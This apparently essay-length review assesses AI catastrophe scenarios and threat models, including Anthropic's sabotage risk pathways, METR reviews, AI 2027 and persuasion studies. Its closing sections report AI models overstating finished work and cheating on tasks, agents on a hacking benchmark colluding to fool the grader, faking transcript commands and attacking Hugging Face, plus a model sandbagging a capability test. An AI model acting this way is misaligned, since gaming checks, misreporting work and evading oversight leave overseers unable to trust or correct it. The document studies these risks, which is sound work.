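| A machine that maximises some quantity | No answer, because nothing explains how anyone builds it | Make it maximise less hard, limit its side effects, or teach it the right goal from human behaviour |
| AI that grows out of language models, or out of training by reward | Plausible | No answer, because nothing explains how it causes a catastrophe |
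| Shah's own: a general-purpose network adapts badly when the world changes | Debatable, but more likely than not | Train on a better objective, inspect what the network has learned, search for bad cases, choose better training data, or switch to a safe fallback in unfamiliar situations |

In Shah's own threat model, training on many different tasks gives a network general skills. When something like a pandemic changes the world, those skills let the network adapt and stay influential, but it no longer does what people want. Each remedy in the last row applies to one step in that sequence. For example, a company could train a network on data from before a pandemic and check whether it falls back on the safe policy when given data from the pandemic.

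Shah also insisted that both halves be about the same AI. If the system that people know how to build is a chatbot and the system that takes over is a perfect planner, the story is about two different AIs. He didn't think anyone yet had a compelling example of a threat model with both halves. By his test, the vault story has a detailed risk model and a thin development model. Its authors worried that AI systems which search for plans by predicted results might prove so effective that somebody would build them, but they didn't explain how a company would come to build one.

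In November 2022, DeepMind's safety team tried to find out whether the field had done any better. *Threat Model Literature Review* covers ten threat models, including both parts of *What failure looks like*, Critch's Production Web, Cotra's story about Alex, and the latest version of Shah's own story. The team judged each threat model by how well it helped researchers think of projects and choose between them.

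Some of the ten do test plans. Cotra's story goes through the obvious precautions, such as collecting better human feedback, training on more varied tasks and asking Alex to explain itself. Alex can satisfy all of them while still deceiving its trainers, so Cotra expected these precautions to help little and had more hope for methods that change what Alex is trying to do. Hubinger considered a plan to look inside a network for signs of deception and train it until the signs disappear. That could leave a network whose deception is too subtle for the tools to find, so he proposed using the tools early in training instead, to prevent deception from developing.

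The accompanying post, DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk*, describes the threat model that team members agreed on. They assumed that misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe and asked what had most likely happened, without estimating how likely a catastrophe was. In their development model, the AI is a larger version of the systems of the time, with further training on human feedback and few fundamental innovations. In their risk model, a mixture of outer and inner misalignment, with somewhat more of the inner kind, leads the system to plan towards a goal its designers didn't intend. The system seeks power and hides its intentions, so nobody catches it. Important people fail to understand the warnings, and researchers can't reliably interpret the network's internal workings.

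The team concluded that researchers disagree less than they seem to. Five of the ten threat models combined outer and inner misalignment with a system that seeks power. The researchers still disagreed about how hard alignment is and what would count as solving it. The comparison also exposed a gap, since none of the ten described inner misalignment causing a catastrophe through many interacting systems that nobody can stop.

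DeepMind said the exercise was meant to improve research priorities, but the post names no project that it started, stopped or moved up the list. In a later review, one of the authors endorsed the categories and mentioned using them in talks about alignment, but remained unsure how likely the deception step was for language models. The review is therefore useful for teaching and for finding gaps, but it isn't evidence that the stories redirected anyone's research.

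### Policies and company safeguards

Stories can also test laws. For example, any government considering rules like those in the strict-regulator version of Critch's Production Web would have to decide how to stop companies from leaving.

In an invented round of the builder's game, a government requires companies to halt training when a model passes a test of dangerous skills. In the failure story, a model in 2028 recognises the test and deliberately does badly. Its score stays under the limit, so training continues without anyone breaking the law. The government could instead base the limit on the computing power used in training, which a model can't fake. Then a company splits one large training run into three smaller ones, each under the limit. The government could respond by counting related runs together.

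Each of these stories improves the law, but Christiano's veto would be the wrong way to judge it. Every law, including the laws against burglary, fails in some plausible story, and so does having no law. A legislator has to compare how often and how badly each option would fail. A story can expose a missing clause, but that comparison requires other evidence.

AI companies have begun to use failure stories for the opposite purpose, listing ways their own models could cause a catastrophe and arguing that each is unlikely to succeed. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did this for the models that Anthropic, the company behind the AI system Claude, had deployed by the summer of 2025. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky, who had earlier told stylised stories of AI catastrophe, co-wrote the report, and Hubinger was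 one of its two internal reviewers.

The full report from Anthropic (2025) covers each of these pathways separately, including whether the model is capable enough, whether it has goals that would lead it to try, whether people would notice and respond, and whether anything else about the pathway makes it harder. The evidence was more reassuring about schemes that a model would have to carry out reliably over a long period while avoiding detection than about harm from a single action.

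By February 2026 Anthropic had eight named pathways in its risk report:

- doing many pieces of safety research slightly worse than it could
- sabotaging particular safety research projects
- planting hidden weaknesses in code that a later misaligned model could use
- corrupting the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
- running inside the company without permission over a long period
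- sabotaging research at other large AI developers
- sabotaging decisions in major governments.

These are threat models rather than stories, since they have no dates or people. A safety engineer could turn the fourth into a story by describing how a model adds a few hundred examples to a data set on a Tuesday, who reviews the data set, and what the reviewer would see. The company has an advantage in a story like this, because the failure happens only if every step succeeds, and the company has to stop only one. But it has to do this for every pathway, including any it hasn't thought of.

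Listing pathways doesn't show that the list is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explicitly includes "threat modeling is sufficient" among its eight main claims about misalignment. A critic could challenge that claim by describing a believable pathway that the report doesn't list. This is probably the most useful contribution a new failure story could make to such a report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report runs to 186 pages and raises the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

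METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot assessment of one of these dangers at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The danger was rogue deployment, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission. Studying the same danger at four companies makes it harder for any one of them to define it in a way that suits its own safeguards.

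METR also reviews Anthropic's reports, and the reports have changed during the process. In March 2026 METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions of a report on sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. In May METR (2026) did the same for a section on the risks of AI automating research, and expected Anthropic to publish a version with similar changes. AI Impacts similarly had authors revise their vignettes until the objections subsided, and both processes have the same weakness, which is that revision can improve the written argument without the company improving a safeguard.

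*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October and covers the August report. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

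The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted parts of the review or blocked its publication, but it did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions. Anthropic gave METR much more access for a second review, of the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

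The October review's explanation matters more than its rating. If a pathway fails because the model can't yet carry out one step, the story becomes plausible as soon as a model can. Anthropic would then need a safeguard that blocks a different step, and would have to show that the safeguard works on a model that can carry out all the other steps.

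## Did the stories give outsiders a tangible picture?

Anthropic and METR can argue about whether a list of pathways is complete because both already accept that an AI system might sabotage its makers' work. Most people have never pictured such a thing. They include people thinking of joining the field, machine-learning researchers, government officials and the general public. A story that helps one of these groups may not help another.

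The stories of 2019 to 2022 were written mostly for people already thinking about AI. Newcomers probably read them anyway, because the stories appeared on the forums where people go to learn about alignment.

Machine-learning researchers were harder to reach. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts in 2022 and found that they preferred technical, less philosophical material written by people in their own field, as Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field then surveyed 111 experts. Of the academics among them, 70% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as staying switched on. Many takeover stories depend on that idea. For the alignment problem, the figure was 30%. These results give little sign that the forums' ideas had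 spread far, although someone can read a story without learning the jargon.

### Two essays and a request

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, from June 2022, is for a wider readership, including people who can't see how software could beat an army. Karnofsky argued that AI systems no smarter than people could win by numbers, because whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could make money, recruit human allies and set up bases where nobody could easily switch them off. The essay sets aside the question of why AI systems would want to defeat people. It also argues that AI could do these things without telling a story in which anyone does them, and Ngo wanted a short scenario to fill that gap.

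*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* explains why a company might carry on despite a warning sign. At first, companies train customer-service systems on satisfaction ratings and penalise them for misbehaving, so incidents become rarer. This could mean that the systems have become honest or that they have learned not to get caught. Later, when AI is far more capable, one person wants to stop because nobody can explain an old case in which an AI stole money. Another points to a chart showing that incidents have almost vanished, and adds that if their company stops, a less cautious one will carry on.

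It's a good scene because the second speaker sounds reasonable. But Karnofsky calls the two people A and B, and gives no year or company names. The story also assumes that the world makes few preparations. It relies on earlier essays in the series, so a newcomer has to read a lot before it makes sense.

The need was still there almost two years later. In November 2024 the author of *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes*, who was sympathetic to the cause, admitted to struggling to picture what a catastrophe would look like. Colleagues, friends and family had the same trouble. The author wanted examples of about 500 words, each answering four questions:

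- What was the AI for, and why did people think it was worth releasing?
- What was wrong with its aims, and what did it do as a result?
- How did it physically hurt people, and why couldn't anyone stop it?
- Why didn't thoughtful designers see this coming?

The AI also had to be "powerful, but somewhat limited", so that people who doubt that human-level AI is possible would take the example seriously. *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes* found fault with introductions published between 2020 and 2024 by the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, 80,000 Hours and *Vox*. The list doesn't include Karnofsky's essays, so the author may not have known about them. One reader suggested a short story by Gwern Branwen, but guessed it was too long.

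This was one person's post, and it attracted little attention. Still, its author was an easy reader to satisfy, because they already used the Effective Altruism Forum and wanted to be convinced. The request may also be almost impossible to meet. An AI limited enough for a sceptic to believe in will have trouble killing large numbers of people while everyone tries to stop it, and explaining how it succeeds takes space. The invented story of Ines Okafor is more than 200 words long, and the only harm it describes is wasted money.

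### A million visitors

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, was published on 3 April 2025 and is the best test so far of whether a failure story can reach outsiders. It grew directly out of the vignettes of 2021. According to a *New York Times* column that The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), several predictions in *What 2026 looks like* had come true, which convinced Kokotajlo that this kind of forecasting was valuable and that he was good at it. He then wrote detailed internal reports at OpenAI about how a race to build human-level AI might go. After leaving in 2024, he teamed up with Eli Lifland, a researcher with a good forecasting record. Their group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions, then brought in the blogger Scott Alexander to turn them into a narrative.

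They kept Kokotajlo's rule of writing forwards, and when they reached an ending they threw the draft away and started again. The published version has a second ending that partly breaks the rule, because they wrote it to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for the leading American laboratories. By March 2027 it is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times human speed. Agent-3 deceives people to earn reward. The safety team sees less lying as training goes on, but can't tell whether the model is becoming honest or better at hiding its lies. Its successor, Agent-4, plans to make the next model loyal to itself. The company finds evidence of this, somebody leaks a memo about it to *The New York Times*, and a committee of ten executives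 and officials has to decide whether to freeze Agent-4 while China is two months behind. The story has one ending in which the committee presses on and humanity dies out, and another in which it slows down.

Karnofsky's A and B have much the same argument, but this story adds a date, a leaked memo and ten people who have to vote. A reader who knows nothing about machine learning can still have an opinion about how the ten should vote.

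The audience was large for the genre. About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, which also made a video version. Chana Messinger (2025) reported in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that the video had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time by late December 2025. That averages a little over nine minutes per view, and the video lasts more than half an hour, so many viewers can't have seen either ending.

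The story also reached JD Vance, the American vice-president. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," referring to Kokotajlo, a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. 80,000 Hours used a clip of the remark in its video. None of the stories from 2019 to 2022 is known to have had a reader that powerful.

### What the critics disliked

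Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the columnist in The Star that the forecast didn't seem to rest on scientific evidence or on how AI was actually developing. The columnist thought the exercise was worth doing, but doubted that AI systems which write superb code would automatically pick up the other skills they need. He also worried that a dramatic story would miss duller outcomes, such as one in which AI mostly works as intended and causes little trouble. Lifland had described the method as taking what the group thought would happen and trying "to make it engaging", a step where good-story bias could enter.

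El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises the scenario and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describing both as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues claimed less. They presented their scenario as a best guess but also as one of many possible futures, and one of its endings is hopeful. If an academic critic can take a single path for a near-certainty, someone who watched nine minutes of the video could too. Kokotajlo's own view was not so far from El Louadi's description, though, since he had put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

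People also disagreed about whether a story or an argument requires more trust from its audience. The video's makers explained in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that they began with a story because it would give strangers a reason to watch. They thought a video arguing for the danger might work only on viewers who already trusted them. One reader had the opposite intuition, because someone making an argument lays out the assumptions and alternatives, while a storyteller asks the audience to accept a long list of specific predictions.

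They may both be right, because they are talking about different things. Adopting a story's conclusions takes much more trust than watching it. Under Messinger's *Retrospective*, another commenter argued that the conclusions of *AI 2027* largely restate its authors' intuitions, and that critics had found the same problem in the statistical model behind its dates. The commenter asked whether people who finish the video know this. The website has supplements that set out the research, but viewers have to look for them.

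### The date in the title

Outsiders are most likely to remember the year in AI 2027's title, which is easy to misread. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. These are compatible, because someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think human-level AI will probably come after 2028.

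The authors have since revised their dates several times. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

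The largest revision came on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland's group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the story. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect AI to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

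For much of 2026, someone who remembered only the title would have expected events too early by the authors' own estimates, but by the end of the year would have roughly agreed with them again. Dates make a story easy to picture and check, but corrections to a popular story reach far fewer people than the story itself, and few of the video's viewers will have followed the updates.

The picture of *how* things go wrong doesn't go out of date so quickly. The lesson that training can make an AI better at hiding its lies doesn't depend on the 2027 date. But a viewer can't learn from the story how likely this is compared with other dangers. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) made this point about the thought experiments in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. The expert said they are wonderful stories, which makes the subject easy to talk about,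 but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

### Stories, arguments and headlines in experiments

We can't tell from the size of an audience what people believed afterwards. A proper test would be to give some people a story about AI takeover, others an argument of the same length, and others something unrelated, and then ask them all how a catastrophe might happen and how likely it is. Nobody seems to have run exactly this experiment, though several studies have come close.

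Field's survey came closest to testing this. Experts rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an influential warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and, for comparison, a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. The experts became slightly more worried, but the change was not statistically significant, and the vivid scenario changed their ratings about as much as the magazine article did. Asked what was wrong with the reading, one expert replied, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Readers liked Russell's text best.

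Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It still counts against the hope that one good story will persuade machine-learning researchers, and it fits what Gates heard from them in 2022.

Short arguments don't change the public's views much either. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), AI Impacts asked roughly 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, before and after they read one short argument. In the main poll, the average answer rose by only about 1.3%. A fifth of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. One argument was a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music. People found it more compelling than most of the real ones, so many of the answers were probably noise.

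An accident in the first round of the poll is more informative. AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates tended to rise. Stories almost never come with a list of objections, so if a future experiment finds that they persuade better than arguments, the researchers will have to check whether the missing objections explain the difference.

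A longer argument had a larger effect on a friendlier audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event where Soares talked about the danger for 13 minutes and then took questions for about 50. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 percentage points, and they also became more confident in their answers. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

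These people had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the survey. Still, an hour of argument with no plot appears to have moved newcomers much more than people who knew the subject. If *AI 2027* moved newcomers too, that might be mainly because the subject was new to them, rather than because they were reading a story.

The largest experiments used headlines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present-day harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment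 and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings on a ten-point scale in the third experiment rose by 0.31, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems like bias, misinformation and job losses. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present-day harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction and didn't recur in the third experiment. Every group thought present-day harms were more likely than catastrophe. These results answer the common complaint that failure stories distract from present-day harms, at least for individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating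 AI as human, adds that the result leaves open whether such narratives shift institutions' attention and funding.

A headline has little of the detail of a concrete story. The best evidence on the effect of making a danger tangible comes from research on other subjects. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had some participants write a story about their own lives with an AI system that suggested the next few words. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about having to wait 14 months for an appointment with a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the participant's day. Other participants read an expert's story about science funding or satellites, or used the same system to write about something irrelevant.

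Writing a personal story made the issue feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. An effect of that size moves an average person to about the 64th percentile of the comparison group. The effect on support for action was less consistent. Support rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, and people who already knew something about science funding hardly changed their minds.

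Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a bigger change on satellites because the subject is less polarising. They also used different questions in the two experiments, which may explain part of the gap. A vivid story can make a risk feel close without much changing what people want done about it, and this may happen with AI safety if it becomes a partisan issue.

### From attention to action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that stories like *AI 2027* are the wrong way to mobilise the public. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, of which jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst. They also compared message styles, and vivid stories about somebody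 else's experience did worse than plain statements of a risk to jobs or children.

The authors work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have relevant experience, but they also have a strategy to recommend. Their test is limited evidence here because the messages were single statements, too short to make a takeover tangible, and because choosing a message in a survey is not the same as signing a petition. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about a petition for responsible AI development in their earlier experiments, but their main article doesn't give the result.

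Internet search data support the same conclusion. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through years of public warnings, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Those reports were also failure stories. They named the product and the child and described real conversations, so readers didn't have to wonder whether the details were invented. They come close to answering all four questions in the 2024 request.

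*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is the obvious counterexample. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that raised public concern. They explain that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, so the film only had to extend something familiar. If that is right, stories about AI takeover should become more effective as people see more real incidents, whatever the writers do.

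The video passed ten million views in early 2026, but its makers seem to have found that a story wasn't enough. In *New Video*, ChanaMessinger and Floyd (2026) looked back at it and at a second film about a real AI failure, and felt that they had been talking around the message they most wanted to share. Their next video was about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

*AI 2027* didn't ask its readers to do anything. Its authors said that it was not a recommendation and that their goal was accuracy. They made recommendations later. By August 2026 they had published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and a proposal for regulating American companies, both of which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead mention in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

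It is hard to point to a law or a company decision that followed from the original story. Vance is the most telling case, because he had read it and said he was worried. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, since China might not pause too. In the story, OpenBrain's executives use the same argument against freezing Agent-4.

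## How well have the stories matched what happened?

Most of these authors said in advance that events would not follow their stories. Kokotajlo challenged critics of *What 2026 looks like* to show an equally detailed history of their own from 2021. Hardly anyone else wrote one, so the challenge rules out nearly all criticism.

Accuracy still matters, because readers use an author's record to decide whether to believe the next story. Collier found parts of *AI 2027* implausible, but the success of the earlier story made them harder to dismiss. When Collier asked how much weight that success deserved, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." Accuracy also matters for stories whose authors disclaim every detail, because if a story represents a class of failures, failures of that class should eventually occur.

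### Five years of "What 2026 looks like"

At least three people have graded Kokotajlo's story in public. Kokotajlo went through it with Collier in 2026. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right," then listed exceptions. The most systematic assessment is Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which covers 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Spicer judged 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The post's own totals for the last two groups are each one too low. The share Spicer judged fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

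None of these gradings is fully independent. Alexander wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Spicer spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, another of Kokotajlo's co-authors. Their assessments, together with later events, give this record:

| Year | In the story | What happened | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The big AI companies have models the size of GPT-3 that also handle images; chatbots are fun but shallow | ChatGPT came out in November and was a hit; public models were somewhat weaker than Kokotajlo expected | Good, slightly too fast |
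| 2023 | Wild hype; a top model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earns it back within a year or so | Wild hype; training costs passed $100 million; OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $2 billion a year | Good |
| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations; chatbot growth slows; new factories ease the chip shortage; AI propaganda spreads | The compute figure was about right; chatbots kept growing; the shortage got worse; little propaganda was visible | Mixed |
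| 2025 | Models improve by running longer before they answer; training on games such as Diplomacy produces agents | Longer reasoning and agents both arrived, but through training on maths, coding and web research | Right direction, wrong route |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants; the internet splits into political territories; chatbots talk about their feelings | More than a billion people use AI; the internet did not split; companies gave their chatbots different personalities | Good on assistants, poor on politics |

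Kokotajlo's most accurate predictions were about how AI systems would improve. In 2021, chatbots answered with almost no intermediate reasoning. He imagined models that write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of models that pass work to one another, which he called bureaucracies. Developers now call the first idea chain of thought, and the second resembles today's agent frameworks. In the story, the notes often turn into gibberish in 2024, and in 2025 companies care less about making models bigger than about running them longer. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked himself what the obvious next step was, and felt he had been lucky with the exact years.

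Kokotajlo's most precise correct forecast was the amount of computation used in the largest training run of 2024. In June of that year, a reader noticed that his figure exactly matched the central estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute. This was also his easiest claim to check, but he seems to have added it only after publishing the story, when a draft newsletter summary mentioned training compute as the kind of quantity he had not forecast.

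The sentence just before that number says nobody trains anything substantially bigger in 2024. Spicer listed this among the three most impressive predictions. Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. Spicer first supported the score for the compute figure with a model trained on less than a tenth of the predicted amount, until a commenter suggested a better example, Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵.

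The biggest miss was about propaganda. Kokotajlo had expected technology companies to use AI to push users towards left-wing views, and conservatives to build their own online services in response. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and several companies became neutral or changed sides. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but later in the conversation he said that the effect of propaganda might be as large as he had predicted or close to nothing. The effect is hard to measure because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

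He also expected chip factories to appear much faster than they did. Spicer found that seven had opened between 2022 and 2024, and that three of them seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, but none seemed able to make the most advanced kind.

Kokotajlo has judged his prediction about chatbot feelings differently at different times. Early in 2023, one reader called it prescient because people were complaining online that Microsoft had silenced its Bing chatbot. Kokotajlo reversed that verdict in October. Later, after Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have, he wondered whether he had been right the first time. He told Collier that the prediction was partly right and partly wrong, and that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. He never specified in the text what would settle the question, so each new product could change the answer.

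A list of hits and misses leaves out what the author never mentioned. In the story's 2025, AI systems almost never have a useful idea for alignment research, and in its 2026 the main danger is their effect on politics. No AI agents in the story break into another company's computers. According to notes on a podcast by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, by July 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model known for a result on an Erdős math problem, and had paused its internal use after it escaped its test environment.

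One reader of the 2021 post did better on this point. In a rival list of predictions written in half an hour, the reader said that by 2026 AI would be great at using hacking tools, enough to cause global instability. The prediction about hacking came true, though the instability hasn't followed. The reader also correctly predicted that in 2023 AI would pass the bar exam and Musk would return to AI development, but expected the best models to get only about 40% on a mathematics benchmark in 2024, a score that models had already passed in 2022. The list doesn't quite meet Kokotajlo's challenge, because it isn't a connected history. But it makes it harder to credit the story form for his accuracy, since someone who followed the field closely could do fairly well without it.

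The published years also stop before anything goes catastrophically wrong. Kokotajlo later warned that readers who expected advanced AI to take twenty years or more had found the story reasonable without noticing that it was heading for a takeover. His record so far is good evidence that he understood how AI products would develop, but much weaker evidence that he understood how they would fail.

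### Work that looks finished

Christiano's stories can't be scored this way because they have no dates and hardly any numbers, but readers can compare the mechanism they describe with what happened. In both stories, people train AI on what they can measure, and the systems become better at appearing to perform well than at actually doing so.

Ryan Greenblatt reported something similar in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, drawing mostly on experience working with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long or difficult tasks, the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without making that clear. Greenblatt thought AI systems were learning to make their output *seem* good faster than learning to make it good, especially where the output was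 hard to check.

Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published result. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. Models tended to skip the tricky parts, where a failure would have been obvious. Their reports had long lists of completed items, sometimes with check marks.

Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped, but not reliably. When a model set up its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a gentler review. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that a task was complete when it wasn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated looked better even though they accomplished less. These reviewers resemble the auditors in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Greenblatt names as one path by which the problem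 could grow into a takeover.

The differences are just as clear. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't. Christiano's AI systems never reveal their failures so easily. Opus 4.6 was also noticeably better than Opus 4.5, so the trend over that short period was the opposite of the one in the story. Greenblatt doesn't think the models have coherent goals of their own or sabotage work on purpose, and suspects they have a jumble of habits that happened to score well in training. That fits Christiano's 2021 story, where the systems have no secret goals either, but not Part II of *What failure looks like*, where systems seek influence and behave well to get it.

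Greenblatt's evidence comes from one researcher's unusual experience. Greenblatt gives models tasks near the limit of their ability and leaves them running alone for long periods, and expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see less of this behavior. In many cases, it was also unclear whether a model was misaligned or just not capable enough.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

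A more dramatic case came three months later, on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the attack worked. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw didn't allow an attack.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal store, where each could see traces of the others. One agent with an impossible task began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

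Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they got the flag. So they divided up the work of fooling it. Some tried to swap the target software for a version they could break, while others tried to alter their own transcripts or tamper with the grading. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put the transcript check in place.

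About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done it mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Around 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained faked commands, where the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the fakes the investigators saw were small.

In Christiano's sensor story, AI systems tamper with cameras because people judge them by what the cameras show. Transcripts played the same role here. The investigators also needed AI to check on AI, a problem Christiano had described. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. The newsletter Platformer quotes their admission that they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been testing, had lied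 in its analysis.

But Christiano wrote about whole economies, in which people spend years handing over factories, armies and courts until they can't take them back. This incident lasted a few days, during one company's test. His catastrophe also depends on people being unable to follow the evidence even when someone explains it. The agents' reasoning was mostly readable, and three people reconstructed the main events, although there was far too much material to read in full. And the influence-seeking systems in his 2019 story wait to act until people can no longer recover. These agents mostly tried to pass a test, and they misbehaved while people could still shut them down.

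The ExploitGym agents cooperated more than the AI systems in the sensor story, which were not all on the same side. They formed teams and took assignments from one another, though they had no instructions to cooperate. To get information for the rest, some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing.

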